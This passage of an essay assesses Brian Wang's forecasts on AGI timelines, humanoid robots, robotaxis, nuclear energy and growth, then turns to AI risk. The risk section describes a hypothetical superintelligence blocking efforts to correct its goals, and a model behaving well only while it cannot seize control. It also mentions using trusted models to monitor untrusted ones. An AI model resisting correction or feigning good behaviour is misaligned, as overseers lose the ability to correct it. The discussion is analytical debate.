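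Whether this counts against AGI depends on which human the machine has to match. Wang uses the usual definition, which doesn't specify this. Hardly anyone could complete 41% of a mixed set of freelance projects to a professional standard, so a model that does outperforms most individuals on that test. But "any intellectual task" most naturally means every task that some competent person can do, and under that reading the failures at Epoch are enough to rule AGI out.

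### "Debatable" and "clear"

| Forecast | Wang's date | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Technical" AGI | About 2025 | Undecidable, because "technical" has no test |
| "Real deal" AGI | Late 2025 to 2026, or up to 2029 with delays | Unmet, but still open |
| Debatable AGI | 2025 | Met, but people were already debating it in 2023 |
| Clear AGI | 2026 | Unmet |
| Debatable superintelligence | 2026 | Undecidable |
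| Clear superintelligence | 2027 | Not yet due |

The word "debatable" makes Wang's forecast almost impossible to get wrong, because it only requires one person to claim that AGI is here and another to disagree. That standard had already been met in 2023, when Microsoft researchers described GPT-4 as an early, incomplete version of AGI. Later that year, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig published an essay called "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here".

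Naming Grok 4 made the forecast more specific. The model came out in July 2025, but Musk doesn't seem to have thought it was AGI. That September he wrote that xAI now had a chance of reaching AGI with Grok 5, and that he had never thought so before.

"Clear" is a much better word, because a clear case of AGI shouldn't leave informed people arguing, and they still are. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought "we're there". According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man defined AGI or gave a test for it, and researchers have no generally accepted definition or test.

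According to the same report, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions, and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning between moves. ARC Prize, which runs the test, warns that even a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The AGI Society also notes that a different OpenAI model produced the Navier-Stokes proof, while Astra formalised and checked it. Combining the best results of several systems doesn't show that any one of them is general.

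The AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had already proposed a test of ten very different tasks, in which success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. If Wang had tied "clear AGI" to that test, readers could check his forecast without asking whose opinion counts as reasonable.

Wang also gives two conflicting definitions of superintelligence. He starts with Bostrom's, which requires a machine to far surpass the best people even in wisdom and social skills. He then says superintelligence ranges from a computer just a little smarter than a human to one trillions of times smarter. A machine could meet the second definition years before the first, so Wang could declare success at the end of 2027 even if superintelligence still looked doubtful.

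Wang makes matters worse by claiming that people who still say in 2028-2029 that superintelligence isn't here will be "viewed as just in denial". Widespread disagreement should be the best evidence that superintelligence is not clear, but Wang dismisses it in advance. He also doesn't specify who will view doubters this way, and his own readers may well do so whatever happens.

Wang could still be right about the doubters. Nobody argues that people play chess better than computers, because the computers win every match. Proofs can settle arguments about mathematics in the same way. Wisdom and social skill have no comparable test, so people could reasonably keep disagreeing about them long after AI has overtaken mathematicians. A fair version of his claim would name a group and a threshold, such as 90% of researchers at a major AI conference in 2029 agreeing that some system meets Bostrom's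 definition.

### Other forecasters

Wang's forecast of superintelligence in 2027 was early even among people who expected very fast progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, had AI passing the human level in mid-2027 and reaching superintelligence by early 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In that scenario, coding agents become good enough to speed up AI research, and the faster research leads to superintelligence. Wang's argument relies far more on the number of chips.

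*My AI Predictions for 2027* makes an opposing forecast, written so that it could be proved wrong. It predicts that at the end of 2027, AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself, and people will still use "superintelligence" to mean something in the future.

Opinion has since moved towards Wang. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), leading AI developers were saying by August that the singularity had begun, in the sense that machines were starting to accelerate their own development, eighteen months after Wang had put "now" in his headline. In November, Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) reported that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027. That was the early end of a range, however, whereas Wang had predicted that the argument would be over in 2027.

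Sceptics now have less reason for confidence. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that the public, experienced forecasters and AI experts had all underestimated progress. Company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

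If Wang's forecasts ran late by the same proportion, the clear superintelligence he predicted in February 2025 would arrive between the end of 2027 and the middle of 2033. This is only a rough guide, because Todd derived the rule from much shorter forecasts. The early end of the range looks unlikely, since it would require models that can't yet meet one research group's standard for its own staff to become much better than the best people in practically every field within thirteen months. Adding chips at xAI's recent rate won't be enough to do that. It would also take the kind of feedback described in *AI 2027*, in which AI does most of the work of improving AI.

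## Robots, economic abundance and the dangers of AI

Wang's forecasts of prosperity have not always depended on superintelligence. In 2008 he described a "mundane singularity", in which people would get many of the benefits expected from a singularity without AGI or molecular nanotechnology.

### The mundane singularity

He was answering critics such as Richard Jones, a British physicist who had written in IEEE Spectrum that June about the obstacles to tiny robots. At a scale of a few nanometres, water molecules batter a machine and surfaces stick to each other, so gears and rods copied from ordinary engineering would work badly. Living cells are full of machines that size, but they are soft and make use of the battering. Jones concluded that useful nanomachines would look more like biology than like miniature factories.

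Wang's reply works even if Jones was right. He argued that cheap energy, better medicine and faster transport could come from technologies that already existed or soon would. Later versions of his list included self-driving cars and mass-produced skyscrapers. His argument was an improvement on his 2006 predictions, dozens of which depended on a single nanofactory. But the difficulty was now economic and political rather than physical, because somebody still had to pay for these things and build them on an enormous scale.

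### 450 times as much nuclear power

Energy shows how enormous. Wang imagined 10 billion people using 100,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) each per year, nearly eight times the electricity that an average American uses. That comes to 1,000 trillion kWh a year, more than 30 times what the whole world generated in 2024. Wang would have met it with about 450 times the nuclear output of the time. (Reactors produced about 2.6 trillion kWh in 2008, so 385 times would have been enough.)

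A large reactor produces roughly 8 billion kWh a year, so the plan needs about 127,000 of them, and the world has about 440. Building the rest in 40 years would mean completing nearly nine a day.

Global nuclear output has barely changed since Wang wrote. It reached a record of about 2.7 trillion kWh in 2024, only slightly above the 2008 figure. Over those 16 years, China raised its output roughly sixfold, while Germany closed its reactors and Japan shut most of its own after the Fukushima accident. If the whole world had expanded at China's pace, a 450-fold increase would still have taken about 55 years. Physics doesn't rule out the plan, but even China's pace is too slow to complete it within a few decades.

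Solar power has done much better. Its output grew from about 12 billion kWh in 2008 to more than 2,000 billion in 2024, although from a tiny base. Wang's broader idea, that ordinary technology could make energy abundant, therefore looks sounder than his choice of technology.

Some of the people building AI now expect it to bring the abundance that Wang had tried to forecast without it. In *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman predicted that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He expects AI to speed up the science behind everything else. He went further on a podcast in December 2026. His examples of what AI might soon make possible included nanobots and a space elevator, according to Sanders (2026) in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. Both had appeared in Wang's early forecasts.

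### Growth of 12-18% a year

In 2012 Wang wrote that world economic growth could reach 12-18% a year from 2020. The world economy would double in about six years at 12% and in a little over four at 18%. China grew by about 15% in the fastest year of its long boom, but it was catching up with richer countries by adopting technology they had already developed, which the world as a whole can't do.

Actual growth was far below this. According to IMF figures, the world economy shrank by about 3% in 2020, grew by more than 6% in 2021, and then grew by between 3% and 4% a year. Over the six years from 2020 to 2025 it grew by a little under 20% in total, whereas at Wang's lower rate it would have almost doubled.

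Wang can't be blamed for missing the pandemic, and his forecast is hard to refute because he wrote "could". But growth was ordinary in the years after the pandemic. Even very capable software can't easily produce 12% growth by itself, because much of the economy consists of moving, building and repairing physical things. Wang's later forecasts add robots to do this work.

### Ten thousand Teslabots

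Wang expected thousands of humanoid robots to be at work in 2025, 50,000 to 1 million in 2026, and a million or more by 2027. After that, robots would build more robots. In February 2025 Wang made the first step more specific, with about 10,000 Teslabots doing useful work in factories in the second half of that year. (Teslabot is the popular name for Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot.)

The number came from Musk. In January 2025 he told investors that Tesla's internal plan called for roughly 10,000 robots that year. He said Tesla probably wouldn't build that many, but that he was confident it would build several thousand, and that they would be doing useful things by December.

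Musk's earlier dates had already slipped. *Tesla's humanoid robots are going to arrive a bit later* (Morris, 2024) reported that Musk had promised working robots in Tesla's factories by the end of 2024, then moved the date to 2025 three months later. He hoped for high production of robots for other companies in 2026.

Tesla missed the 2025 target by a wide margin. *Tesla Optimus Deployment Tracker (2026)* (2026), from the market research seller New Market Pitch, puts the year's production in the hundreds. It also quotes Musk, who said on an earnings call in January 2026 that the robots in the factories were "primarily for learning and data collection rather than performing productive tasks". Wang's forecast was therefore wrong about the robots' work as well as their number. The error about their work matters more, because a few hundred robots doing a real job would have been a promising start.

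The forecast for 2026 would require extraordinary production in the last few months of the year. *Elon Musk predicts 'agonizingly slow' Cybercab and Optimus rollout* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Musk warned in January that early production would be very slow. By April, Tesla planned to start production at its Fremont factory in July, and Musk hoped Optimus would be useful outside the company sometime in 2027, according to TechRepublic's *Tesla Optimus Robot Launch Timeline Targets 2027 Scale* (2026). With a July start, Tesla would have to average about 10,000 robots a month to reach even 50,000 by year's end. Reaching a million would take about 200,000 a month, more than the roughly 138,000 cars a month Tesla built in 2025.

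Wang's forecasts look more accurate if robots from other companies count. A reference list published by IIoT World includes an announcement by Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, that it had shipped more than 5,500 humanoids, and a report that it was aiming for 20,000 in 2026. The 5,500 shipped in 2025, but many went to universities and laboratories, where people were working on the robots and getting little practical use from them. Unitree's target for 2026 is less than half of Wang's lower figure of 50,000, so two more makers would have to do about as well to reach it.

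### Could 150,000 robots double Tesla's output?

Wang also claimed that 150,000 Teslabots could double what Tesla produces. Tesla had about 140,000 employees at the end of 2023 and 125,000 a year later, so if each robot did the work of one employee, 150,000 of them would more than double its labour.

This is cautious in one respect. A robot running 20 hours a day, seven days a week, would work as many hours as three or four people. If it also matched a person's speed, Tesla would need far fewer than 150,000 robots.

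But doubling a car company's labour wouldn't by itself double its output, because the company would also need more presses, paint shops, batteries and parts, and enough customers to buy the extra cars. Tesla's immediate problem was a lack of customers rather than workers. By its own reports, its factories could make more than 2.3 million vehicles a year, but it made about 1.65 million in 2025, so it could have raised output by some 40% with the plants it already had. Robots might still help by making the cars cheaper, but adding more of them doesn't guarantee that costs would fall or demand would rise.

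Robots would matter much more to economic growth if they built other robots than if they built cars. Suppose a robot costs $30,000 and earns its owner $30,000 a year after electricity and repairs. An owner who spent all the earnings on more robots would double the fleet every year, and 10,000 robots would become a million in under seven years. Doubling like this could eventually produce the growth rates Wang imagined in 2012, because the supply of workers would no longer depend on how many people were born.

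Wang's dates require the fleet to grow tenfold each year, from 10,000 robots in 2025 to a million in 2027, so people and conventional machines would have to build nearly all of the early ones. The robots also need motors, chips and magnets from other factories, and the fleet can grow only as fast as the supply of the scarcest part. In 2025, for example, Musk told investors that China's export controls on rare-earth magnets were affecting Tesla's Optimus robot.

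### Robotaxis

In the same February 2025 post, Wang forecast an "unsupervised general robotaxi" for the second half of that year. "Unsupervised" means no person monitors the driving. Wang didn't define "general", but it ought to mean more than a few neighbourhoods of one city.

Tesla opened a small robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. It began offering some rides there without an employee in January 2026. The "unsupervised" part of the forecast therefore came true a few weeks late and on a very small scale, and the "general" part did not come true.

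This miss is less embarrassing than the one about robots. Driverless taxis were in commercial use in 2025, as Wang expected, but the leading company was Waymo, owned by Google's parent, rather than Tesla. Waymo was already carrying paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. Musk had been making premature predictions about robotaxis for years. In 2019 he predicted that Tesla would have a million on the road in 2020.

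### What Wang has said about the dangers

Wang has written far less about whether advanced AI will be safe than about when it will arrive. NextBigFuture passes on warnings from Musk, but Wang doesn't appear to have published his own estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, or a view on how to align AI (get its goals to match what people want). He also doesn't seem to have taken a position on AI laws, the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, Yudkowsky's proposal for a worldwide ban, or the 2026 debate about limiting superintelligence.

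Wang's optimism about technology doesn't show whether he thinks AI is safe. Musk is among the most vocal in promising abundance, yet Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives his "p(doom)", or probability of disaster, as around 20%. Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that a small misalignment could do a great deal of harm once hundreds of millions of people use the same system.

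A number from him would be useful only if he defined what he meant by doom. Axios reports estimates ranging from 99.99%, by the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, to much less likely than nuclear war, by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI. Some of these people mean human extinction, and others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society, so two people who agree completely about the future could still give very different figures.

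Wang's February 2025 post draws on an essay whose second part (Wait But Why, 2015) opens with Bostrom's warning that the entire future of humanity may depend on solving an extremely difficult problem. The essay presents extinction and immortality as the two likely results of superintelligence. In the public part of his post, Wang uses its ideas about accelerating progress but leaves out extinction. That is a serious omission in a forecast of superintelligence within two years, whatever Wang believes about the risk.

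### New dangers and new protections

Wang argued earlier that technology in general brings new protections as well as new dangers. He had worked with two organisations concerned with technological threats.

The Covid-19 pandemic is good evidence for this. Air travel helped the virus spread around the world within weeks, but modern biology let Moderna design a vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. Testing and manufacturing took most of the rest of 2020, and about 1.5 million people had died by the time the first Western country authorised a vaccine. Vaccines still helped because most people were alive to receive them.

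Yudkowsky objects that superintelligence may not leave anyone in that position. People usually make a technology safe by watching it fail, finding out why, and fixing it. A superintelligent machine with the wrong goals would have a reason to stop people from fixing it, because changing its goals would make it less likely to achieve its current ones. If it were also much more capable than they were, it would probably succeed, since it could understand their plans and counter them. People would then have no chance to correct the problem after the first serious failure.

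Yudkowsky noted in 2023 that AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its current abilities, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half that long. He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, enforced if necessary by destroying data centres.

Optimists answer that developers get many tries before any that could be fatal. They release models each somewhat more capable than the last, see what goes wrong, and can use models they trust to monitor those they don't. By the time anyone builds a superintelligence, developers will have had years of practice on systems too weak to take over.

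This is a good reply, but it depends on whether lessons from weak models still hold for strong ones. A model that would seize control if it could has good reason to behave well while it can't, so its good behaviour doesn't prove much. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that Yudkowsky's case deserves suspicion because no observation could disprove it. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in the answer. Their objection is still fair, but an argument can be right even if it is hard to test. For example, nobody can safely test whether an all-out nuclear war would end civilisation.

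Computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was sceptical of D-Wave's quantum computer, takes a position between the two. He reviewed Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in a piece of the same name, and was much less sure of doom than they were. Among his doubts is the claim that a mind's goals are independent of its abilities, so that a brilliant machine could have any goal at all. He doesn't know whether this will hold in practice in the way that matters.

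Recent experience has made some specialists more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40-50% to 5-8%, even assuming that alignment research makes no further progress. Even a 5% chance of extinction is alarming, and the article still argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved.

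Wang's general argument resembles a view in AI safety that companies will pay for safety as they give AI more important jobs, so that protection grows along with the danger. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, Barak (2025) sees some truth in this view but doesn't expect the problem to solve itself, because markets and institutions adapt more slowly than AI improves.

Wang's current timeline, if accurate, weakens his argument about protections. In 2006 he expected very powerful AI in 2035 at the earliest, which would have left decades to develop protections. His current dates leave about two years between AGI and superintelligence. Legislatures often take longer than that to pass a law, and researchers would have few generations of models to practise on.

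### Pausing and setting limits

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The laboratories were to use the time to agree on shared safety rules, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't stop voluntarily. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk, who signed the letter, founded xAI the same year.

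Kurzweil didn't sign, and unlike Wang he published his reasons. He thought "more powerful than GPT-4" was too vague to apply. He also argued that anyone who paused might fall far behind companies or countries that didn't, and that a general pause would delay benefits in medicine, education and clean energy. He preferred safety measures aimed at specific problems.

The vagueness was the easiest of these problems to fix. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which developers can calculate. Competition is much harder to deal with. The letter called for a verifiable pause by all the key companies but gave them no reason to trust each other. Kurzweil's point about benefits is strongest if a delay would lead to deaths and the risk is small. If the chance of extinction is even 5%, a six-month delay that reduced it noticeably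 would justify losing a great deal of medical progress.

By December 2026 even Altman was asking governments to limit how much more intelligent than people AI may become, so that people could still understand it and predict what it would do. He told his podcast hosts that he was a "natural-born tech accelerationist" and had found that conclusion hard to accept, but he wasn't very confident that companies could let AI take over the work of improving AI without something going wrong for people, as Sanders reports. If governments agreed on such a limit before the end of 2027, they could prevent the superintelligence Wang expects that year, however many chips xAI had installed.
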